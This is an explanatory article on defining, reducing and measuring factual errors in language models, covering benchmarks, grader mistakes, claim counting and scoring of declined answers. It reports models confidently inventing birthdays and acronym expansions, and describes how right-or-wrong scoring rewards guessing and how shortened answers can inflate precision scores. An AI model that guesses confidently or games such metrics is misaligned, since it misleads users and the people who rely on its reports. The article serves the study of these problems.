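# Reducing factual errors in language models by fine-tuning and output filtering, and measuring the reduction

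## What counts as a factual error, and where fine-tuning and filtering act

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports, but some of what they write is false. The false statements usually read as smoothly as the true ones, so readers can't easily spot them.

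Developers try to reduce false statements in two main ways. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change the answers it tends to give, or they can add an output filter, which checks the model's text before anyone reads it. They usually report the result as the percentage drop in errors from the old version to the new one on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring. The meaning of that percentage depends first on what the developer counted as an error.

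### Errors and claims

A factual error is a claim in a model's output that is false, or that has no support in the source the model was supposed to rely on. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. This idea comes largely from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which people broke chatbot-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked every one against Wikipedia. Sentences from ChatGPT at that time contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so marking whole sentences true or false would have misdescribed a large part of the text.

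Counting the claims in a text takes some judgement, even before checking whether they are true. Many sentences contain no claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts only statements that describe an event or a state of affairs in the real world, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. It skips a line like "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". It found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories. Some sentences are also hard to split into separate claims. One of the paper's examples says that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, and that point is lost when the sentence is split.

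Errors come in two kinds, depending on what the grader checks the claim against. An ungrounded error is a false claim about the world, made when the model has no document to work from and answers from its training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that places the most recent Summer Olympics in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. A grounded error is a claim that departs from a document the user supplied. In another *HalluLens* example, the document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Paris is historically correct, but the answer is an error because the question was about the document. Similarly, someone who wants a summary of a contract needs the terms in that contract, however unusual they are.

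"Hallucination" is the common name for a plausible factual error that a language model made up, but authors define it differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Bang and colleagues define them as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and distinguish this from "factuality", meaning correctness about the world. Suppose a user asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and the model, whose training text ends in September 2023, answers Tokyo instead of Paris. The answer is a factual error either way, but it is a hallucination only under OpenAI's definition, because it matches the training data.

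*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. A developer could therefore cut grounded errors sharply, leave ungrounded ones unchanged, and truthfully report "fewer hallucinations". Some benchmarks separate the two kinds. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tests only whether long answers stay faithful to a document in the prompt. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), scores that ability separately from answering from the model's memory and answering with a search tool.

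### Why a fluent answer can be false

In an invented example, a user asks a language model who directs the maritime museum in Port Ellery. The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. When the text so far reads "The director of the Port Ellery Maritime Museum is", names get most of the probability because phrases like this one come before a person's name in the training text. The model picks "Dr", then "Helen", then "Marsh". The sentence is grammatical and names a person, as the question requires, but no step checked the name against a list of the museum's staff.

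A model might wrongly name Helen Marsh as a museum's director because the correct name rarely appears in its training data. It can learn grammar from patterns that recur millions of times, but nothing about a museum predicts its director's name. OpenAI compares this to training a program on labelled photographs of pets. With enough examples, the program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

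Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a mathematical bound. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and show that under simplifying assumptions

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Roughly, this is because when many facts appear only once in a sample, many others have probably not appeared at all. A model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text will still put some probability on specific dates for the people whose birthdays are missing, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. National capitals appear many times, so the lower bound on errors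 is close to zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. Later training can teach a model to reply "I don't know", so the result does not show that a finished product must hallucinate.

Models often answer questions even when they do not know the answer. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts: "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn. In November 2025 the same researchers asked three newer chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, one of them a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

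A model can store a rare fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and checking whether it could finish the sentence or answer a direct question at that point. They tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in several phrasings and in both directions (who played at this venue, and where did this band play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably produce 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts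 that they had stored but could not produce directly.

Calderon and colleagues argue that fixing missing knowledge requires changes to the first stage of training, while later training, such as fine-tuning, might fix failed recall. The 95–98% figure probably overstates the models' knowledge of rare facts in general, because the test facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they assemble training text. That text may well not include the staff list of a small museum, for example.

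The answer "Helen Marsh" might also be wrong because the training text is out of date. She may have run the museum but left after the developer stopped collecting text. Better recall would not fix this error, because the model is correctly recalling something that is no longer true.

The question might also rest on a false premise, if Port Ellery has no maritime museum. Bang and colleagues give the example of a request for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. The model's output describes the shop's unique collections. A question about a nonexistent museum or bookshop looks just like the many questions in the training text about real ones. The only good responses are to decline to answer or to point out the mistake.

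### From pretraining to the reader

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. No one has labelled the statements in that text true or false, and the model can learn the false ones too. Many common misconceptions in model output come from these false statements. Fine-tuning covers all changes the developer makes to the model's parameters after pretraining, usually in several steps.

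In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. If the examples include obscure questions answered with "I don't know", the model should become more likely to give that reply to the Port Ellery question and less likely to say "Dr Helen Marsh".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards answers that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without the second model. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues credit both methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters would probably catch those, but few would know who runs the museum in Port Ellery,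 and unless they look it up, they may well prefer a confident name to an admission of ignorance.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the rater with an automatic test. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task, and the developer rewards it when the result matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. General factual questions seldom have such a test, but developers can base the reward on fact-checking instead. Rewarding only correct answers gives the model an incentive to guess, because "I don't know" gets no reward.

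All of these steps change the model itself, and so change which answers it tends to give. They also affect its answers to questions the developer never looked at, for better or worse. Fine-tuning may reduce how often the model names Dr Marsh from one time in two to one in twenty (invented figures again), but it does not block the answer in the remaining cases.

An output filter acts after the model has written its answer and doesn't change the model. It can delete a claim, rewrite it, withhold the whole answer or flag a passage as doubtful. IBM Think reports that Kate Soule of IBM, a company that sells such tools, spoke on the podcast *Mixture of Experts* of a need for "verification layers on top of the models". In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a very simple filter on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice, then judged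 whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the user got no answer. The reported scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to about 9%. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%.

Filters usually remove some right answers, as this one did, because they have to judge which answers are likely to be false and sometimes misjudge. This filter would also miss errors that repeat. If the model invented a director, it would probably give a different name the second time, so the filter would catch the error. But if it named someone who was director until last year, it would give the same name both times, and the filter would let the answer through.

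The deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use and is responsible for its output, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital that summarises patient records. Which methods a deployer can use depends on how much control it has over the model. Many deployers rent a model from its developer and can fine-tune it only within the developer's limits, if at all, but they can nearly always filter its output.

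Retrieval is a third way to reduce factual errors. The system searches the web or a collection of documents and gives the model the results before it answers. This can supply facts missing from training, such as the name of the current director. Retrieval can complicate evaluations of fine-tuning and filtering because it also changes error rates. If a developer tests last year's model without search and this year's with it, some of the improvement may come from search rather than training. In Min and colleagues' 2023 test, Wikipedia supported 71.5% of the facts in biographies from PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, and 58.3% of those from ChatGPT, which didn't. These were different products, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of search, and PerplexityAI's accuracy still dropped steeply for obscure people. Retrieval also introduces another kind of error, since the model can misreport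 the search results.

A claim that a new version makes 40% fewer factual errors therefore leaves three questions open. The first is whether the error rate fell on the same questions, with the same definition of an error and the same access to search. The second is whether it also fell in the deployer's own use, where customers ask things that no benchmark contains. The third is whether the harm from errors fell along with their number. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how much an elevator can carry. If a model stops inventing acronyms but still misstates elevator limits, its error rate falls while the building's owner faces about the same risk as before.

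## How to measure an error rate: prompts, units and graders

Measuring an error rate requires choosing the prompts, the unit to count (false claims or faulty answers), and the grader (the person or model that judges what is false). Any of these choices can raise or lower the measured rate, or reverse the ranking of two models, even when the models stay the same.

### Short questions with one answer

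SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short questions with one right answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. Annotators wrote questions whose answers would not change over time and linked a web page as evidence for each answer. They then read four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and the question stayed in the dataset only if the two agreed.

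A grader model compares each new answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2024 GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Ordinary users would have seen a much lower error rate, because the annotators had removed every question that all four models got right. The score is still useful for comparing models. Kalai and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right, nearly double GPT-4o's score.

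Some of the reference answers are faulty. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and found problems with 2.8% of them. One question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Such faults hardly matter while models miss a quarter of the questions, but they could account for most of the remaining errors of a model that gets 97% right.

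In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more problems, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content, and cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They also relaxed the grading of numbers. The original grader had to reject any number that differed from the reference in its last significant figure, so 8,333 was wrong when the reference gave 8,282 UN volunteers. For that question, the new grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

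During this cleaning, with 1,073 questions left, the new rule for numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 of the easiest questions to keep the test hard, and the score fell to 55.6. Throughout the cleaning, they had used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify hard questions. On the finished set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The selection probably explains part of these differences, since removing questions that a model gets right lowers its score, and related models tend to know similar things.

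These scores are F1 scores, which combine the percentage of all questions answered correctly with the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. They use the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two percentages. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a separate run of the same benchmark by a research organisation, instead reports the percentage of all questions answered correctly because that is easier to interpret. Because Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, its F1 score of 28.3 is higher than the 19.2% of all questions it answered correctly.

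Both versions of SimpleQA test what a model can recall without help. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools got nearly everything right, so the benchmark can't distinguish between products that search the web.

### Long answers and summaries

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that answers short questions accurately also writes accurate long answers. Min and colleagues' FActScore results give some reason to doubt it. In the biographies they checked, facts near the end were supported less often than facts near the start, for every model they tested. They suggest this is because the early facts, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training text, and because one mistake leads to others. A test with one-line answers would miss both effects.

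Tests of long answers use open-ended prompts, such as FActScore's requests for biographies. LongFact, a 2024 prompt set, covers a wider range of subjects. *FactAlign* (2024) uses the part of LongFact about specific objects, which spans 38 topics, and adds an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible. Song and colleagues used VeriScore on several kinds of text and found that a model's score on one task, such as biographies, doesn't necessarily correlate with its score on another, such as long answers to questions. A developer who has cut errors in biographies therefore needs separate evidence that errors have fallen on other tasks.

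Other tests supply a document and check whether the model sticks to it. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard for which every model summarises the same short documents. A detector model called HHEM flags summaries that contain information not in the document, and the error rate is the share flagged. In August 2025, TechRepublic reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini to almost 5% for the weaker models. Vectara has since moved the leaderboard to a larger and harder dataset, so a model's old and new rates are not comparable. In May 2026 the leaderboard covered more than 100 models and used a newer version of the detector, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, its entry in DEV.co's software directory.

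FACTS Grounding uses longer documents, up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as finance, law and medicine. People wrote the requests, and each prompt tells the model to use only the document. Google DeepMind (2024) reports 1,719 examples. Judge models mark an answer accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so one such claim without support fails even a long report. They also fail answers that avoid the question, even if the document supports what those answers say. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told only that it is clean but has some challenges.

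### Prompts drawn from real use

A deployer mostly wants to know how often its own users will see an error, and none of these prompts came from users. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* comes closer. Its 2,104 questions came from topics that many people had shown an interest in, and some still look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". The researchers then chose the least common topics and dropped every question that at least one of five open-weight models answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 15 models tested, got 76.4% right. Its error rate on unfiltered questions from the same users would presumably be much lower, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much lower.

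Measuring a model's error rate in ordinary use requires a random sample of real prompts, including the easy ones. Some developers take such samples from their own traffic, but outsiders usually can't repeat those tests. A random sample also has to be much larger than a set of hard questions to yield the same number of errors. A model that errs on 2% of ordinary questions will make about 20 errors on 1,000 of them, but it might make several hundred on 1,000 hard questions. This is one reason benchmark builders prefer hard questions.

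### How the prompts change the ranking

In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the weaker models on Vectara's leaderboard, with errors in 4.2% of its summaries, about three times the rate for GPT-5. In November it ranked first on the main index of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions that models answer from memory. Grok 4, which had errors in 4.8% of its summaries on Vectara's leaderboard, ranked third.

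The prompts don't explain all of this. The index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines. Claude led because it guessed less, although Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly. Declining questions it would get wrong is a skill that helps a model little when it summarises a document it has been given.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* allows a cleaner comparison because it reports the share of accurate answers for every task. OpenAI's o3 came fourth of 15 models on the closed-book questions, with 57.1%, and fourteenth on the document questions, with 36.2%. An upgrade can also help with one task and hurt another. The share of closed-book answers that were not accurate fell from 36.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 23.6% with Gemini 3 Pro, a relative reduction of 36%. On the document questions, that share rose from 25.8% to 31.0%, a relative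 increase of 20%. On this evidence, a bank that wanted a chatbot to explain its policy documents would have been better off with the older model, even though Google could truthfully have advertised the 36% reduction to it.

These rankings are from 2025, before the release of models such as Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so they no longer show which model is best. They are still good evidence that a model's rank on one kind of prompt poorly predicts its rank on another.

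### Counting by claim or by answer

Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 10 claims each, and a grader finds 50 false claims in 20 of the answers. The error rate is 5% by claim and 20% by answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model and runs the same prompts again, and the grader finds 30 false claims in 18 answers.

| | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) | 40% |
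| Answers with a false claim, out of 100 | 20 (20%) | 18 (18%) | 10% |

The developer can report either the 40% reduction in false claims or the 10% reduction in answers that contain any. The two figures differ because errors cluster in the same answers. Faulty answers went from an average of 2.5 false claims to about 1.7, but few became error-free. The first figure is more useful to an editor who corrects every false statement in a draft, and the second to a law firm that has to reject any memo containing one.

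The number of false claims also depends on the length of the answers. Suppose the new model instead writes 20 claims per answer and 3% of them are false. The claim rate has still fallen by 40%, but the 100 answers now contain 60 false claims, up from 50. In Min and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same share of supported facts in their biographies, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37, so readers of GPT-4's biographies probably saw more unsupported facts.

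### How FActScore counts claims

Min and colleagues began with 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and asked each model for a biography of each person. They set aside any reply in which the model declined. A language model drafted a list of the separate facts in each biography, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The score for one biography is

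supported facts ÷ all facts in the biography,

and the model's FActScore is the average of these scores over all the biographies it wrote.

Averaging error rates across biographies gives short and long ones equal weight. If one biography has 5 unsupported facts out of 10 and another has 2 out of 40, the average of the two rates is 27.5%, though only 7 of the 50 facts (14%) are unsupported.

The irrelevant facts also count in the denominator, so subtracting a FActScore from 100% gives the combined share of unsupported and irrelevant facts. That share is 41.7% for ChatGPT, which scored 58.3%, and 28.5% for PerplexityAI, which scored 71.5%, a reduction of 32%. The published label counts imply that about 32% of ChatGPT's facts were unsupported and 10% irrelevant, compared with 12% and 16% for PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI's irrelevant facts often came from copied search results that had little to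 do with the person. Counting only unsupported facts, the reduction is about 62%. This may overstate the improvement, since some irrelevant facts depend on an earlier unsupported claim.

Unsupported facts are not always false. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence, seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, and three were annotators' mistakes. The rest included subjective statements copied from Wikipedia.

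### Why precision alone rewards short answers

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported, and doesn't count what the model left out. If a model writes 30 facts about someone and 24 are right, it scores 80%. If it writes only the five facts it is most likely to get right, it can score 100%. A developer could therefore raise the score just by training the model to stop early, especially because later facts tend to be less accurate. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of refusals along with the score.

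LongFact and VeriScore include length in the score. SAFE, the automated grader that goes with LongFact, splits an answer into claims and checks them with Google searches. VeriScore also uses web searches, but only for claims that someone could check. *VeriFastScore* (2025) notes that each of these claims has to keep the details, such as time and place, that make clear what it refers to. Both methods then combine precision with a measure of how much the answer covers:

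P = supported claims ÷ all claims

R = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the number of correct claims a full answer should contain. If K is 20, the five-fact biography has a precision of 1 but a recall (R) of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. The longer biography has an F1 of 0.89.

The choice of K can change which model ranks first. *FactAlign* sets K to 100. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) follows VeriScore's rule, which sets K to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a subject area. Under this rule, adding a model that gives long answers can change the other models' scores.

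A large K also creates the opposite problem, because F1 can rise while the model makes more errors. With K at 100, a model that writes 50 claims and gets 40 right has an F1 of 0.53. If training makes it write 100 claims with 75 right, its F1 rises to 0.75, although its precision has fallen from 80% to 75% and each answer now has 25 false claims instead of 10. A higher F1 can be an improvement for someone who wants thorough answers, but it doesn't show that errors have fallen, so a developer also has to publish the number of false claims per answer.

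### How often graders are wrong

Grading short answers is fairly easy. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers to SimpleQA questions, 100 for each of the three marks, and disagreed with the grader model on two. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues graded the same answers ten times and read those whose marks varied most. The grader was less reliable on rounded numbers, correct answers with extra information, and half-refusals, where it was unclear whether the model had tried to answer.

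Long answers are harder to grade because the grader has to find the evidence and then judge many claims. Min and colleagues compared several automated graders with their human annotators and report that the best ones came within two percentage points of the human FActScore. But which grader was best depended on the model that had written the text, which is a problem when comparing two models. The table shows the reduction calculated from the human scores for ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, and from each automated grader's scores.

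| Grader | Facts not rated as supported, ChatGPT | Facts not rated as supported, PerplexityAI | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 41.7% | 28.5% | −32% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 34.9% | 27.7% | −21% |
| LLaMA with Wikipedia passages and a second check | 41.3% | 38.4% | −7% |
| ChatGPT without any passages | 9.9% | 25.2% | +155% |

The LLaMA grader's estimate of the error rate was almost exactly right for ChatGPT's text but too high for PerplexityAI's, so it missed most of the difference between the two systems. When ChatGPT was the grader and had no passages to check against, it accepted 90% of the facts in its own biographies and ranked the two systems in the wrong order.

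A grader's total can be accurate even when many of its individual judgements are wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better than LLaMA at judging single facts, but its mistakes were mostly to accept unsupported facts. LLaMA made mistakes in both directions, and these roughly cancelled out in the total. A grader like LLaMA could therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but bad at identifying which sentence in a report is false.

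Those graders date from 2023, but newer ones also make many mistakes with long documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tested judge models on 320 answers that people had rated. Its published rates imply that people found 68 of the answers ungrounded, meaning that at least one claim lacked support in the document. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 and wrongly failed 69 of the 252 grounded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42. The benchmark averages the verdicts of these two judges.

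A grader's rate of agreement with people, which developers often quote, would not have revealed this. GPT-5 agreed with the human raters on 72% of the answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 76%. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed on 79%, because most of the answers were good. The researchers chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad answers, so a judge could not score well just by passing everything.

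The first version of FACTS Grounding used three older judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same test, with the original instructions, they caught 10, 20 and 19 of the 68 ungrounded answers, respectively. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% on the first version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same prompts under the new judges. The preview may have differed a little from the released model, but stricter judges probably explain most of the drop. A developer who compared last year's score with this year's under different judges could find a large change even if the model's error rate had stayed the same.

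Evidence on some other graders is thinner. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia and reports correlations with the original of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. These correlations compare two automated graders, so they don't show how well either agrees with people. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation), researchers at Vectara acknowledge limitations in current detection methods and propose FaithJudge, a grader model that gets examples of human-annotated errors.

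Human annotators also disagree sometimes. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their biographies to two annotators, who agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which model wrote the text. Agreement was lowest for PerplexityAI, which had the fewest unsupported facts.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Grader mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones (these figures are also invented). A model writes 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The grader flags 180 of the false claims and 294 of the 9,800 true ones, so the measured error rate is 4.7%, though the true rate is 2%. The developer then halves the true rate to 1%. The grader now flags 90 false claims and 297 true ones, so the measured rate falls to 3.9%, a reduction of only 18%.

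The same thing happened on a small scale in Wei and colleagues' check of SimpleQA. The grader marked 56 of the third annotator's 1,000 answers as wrong, but 15 of those were right. Those 15 were fewer than 2% of the right answers, but more than a quarter of the errors the grader recorded.

If the grader's two rates are known, it is easy to undo the distortion. Let s be the share of false claims that the grader catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Then

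measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

which rearranges to

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

In the example, (4.74% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) gives 2%, and (3.87% − 3%) ÷ 87% gives 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

By the same formula, a weak grader makes an improvement look smaller. The measured rate changes by s − f times the change in the true rate, and s − f is 0.87 here. For the two FACTS Grounding judges, s − f averages about 0.36, estimated from the 320 test answers, so a real fall of 10 percentage points in ungrounded answers would be measured as a fall of about 3.6 points.

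People have to label a sample of claims and compare their labels with the grader's to find s and f. The sample needs to be large when errors are rare. If f is 3.5% but the developer believes it is 3%, they will convert a measured error rate of 3.87% to a true rate of 1%, when the true rate is about 0.4%. Estimating an f of around 3% to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 true claims. If the measured rate is below f, the formula gives a negative error rate, a sign that the estimate of f is wrong or the sample is too small.

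The developer also has to measure s and f separately for the old model and the new one, because a grader can treat their writing differently, as the LLaMA grader did with ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the true error rate at 2% but makes the model write in plainer sentences, so the grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims instead of 3%. The measured rate falls from 4.7% to 3.8%, and the developer reports a 21% reduction in errors that is due entirely to the grader making fewer false flags.

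## How to count answers the model declines to give

A reply of "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so a developer has to decide how to count it. The choice matters because a model can make fewer errors just by declining more questions.

### Three error rates

If a grader sorts the results into correct, wrong and declined, the developer can divide the number of wrong answers by three different totals.

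- **All questions.** This rate tells users how often they will get a wrong answer when they ask something.
- **Attempted questions** (correct plus wrong). This rate tells them how often an answer is wrong, once the model has given one.
- **Questions not answered correctly** (wrong plus declined). This rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark from Artificial Analysis, calls it the "hallucination rate".

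In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model to decline more often and tests it on the same 1,000 questions before and after.

| | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 350 | |
| Wrong | 540 | 250 | |
| Declined | 60 | 400 | |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 54% | 25% | 54% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 57% | 42% | 27% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 38% | 57% |

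The developer could truthfully report a reduction of 54%, 27% or 57%. A reader could not tell from any of these figures that the model now gives 50 fewer correct answers.

Two of the rates would also fall if the developer skipped the fine-tuning and withheld a random half of the old model's answers. That would leave about 200 correct answers, 270 wrong ones and 530 declined questions. The error rate over all questions would halve, and the "hallucination rate" would drop from 90% to 34%, a bigger reduction than the fine-tuning achieved. The error rate over attempted questions would stay at 57%, because the remaining answers would be no more reliable than before.

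The fine-tuned model was better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. It declined 340 more questions than the old model, and gave 290 fewer wrong answers and 50 fewer right ones. Withholding 340 answers at random would have removed about 195 wrong ones and 145 right ones.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only the share of correct answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint that this helps explain why models still guess after fine-tuning. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns none, so guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365.

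Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that declines whenever it is unsure, and a copy of it that guesses instead. The copy scores higher on every test that gives no credit for declining, so developers who use such scores to compare and tune their models will tend to end up with the copy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

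Two small OpenAI models show how accuracy can hide errors. The company's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5*, lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues published these SimpleQA results for them:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would put o4-mini above the newer model, which was only two points less accurate but gave about a third as many wrong answers. The newer model was still unreliable, with wrong answers to 54% of the questions it attempted, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The comparison doesn't prove that scoring made o4-mini guess, since the two models probably differ in many other ways.

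### How large the penalty should be

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. Each question includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, where t is a threshold chosen for the benchmark. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

This penalty makes the threshold the exact point at which answering starts to pay. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

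p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Answering beats declining if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (The preprint gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) With a threshold of zero there is no penalty, and the test reverts to ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

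In the invented example, the old model scores 400 points and the new one 350 if there is no penalty for wrong answers. The new model scores higher once the penalty for each wrong answer exceeds 50/290, or about 0.17 points. With a penalty of 1 point, the old model scores −140 and the new one +100. With a penalty of 3 points, they score −1,220 and −400, so a program that declined every question would outscore both with 0.

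Exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used penalties like this. Earlier tests of hallucination have used them too, but mostly without stating them in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues think the instructions should state the threshold. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model, and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. If the threshold is stated, one model can adapt to any penalty. Developers can also build such penalties into training rewards.

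### Objections to the argument

Hallucination is avoidable in principle, though some researchers regard it as inevitable, which would limit how much better scoring could help. The lower bound on hallucination for facts that appear only once in the training text, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), applies only to models that have had no further training after pretraining. As the 2025 preprint points out, a system would never make anything up if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Almost nobody would want to use such a system, so developers still have to find out how many right answers they would lose for a given reduction in errors.

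Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search the web, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Search also doesn't fix reasoning errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

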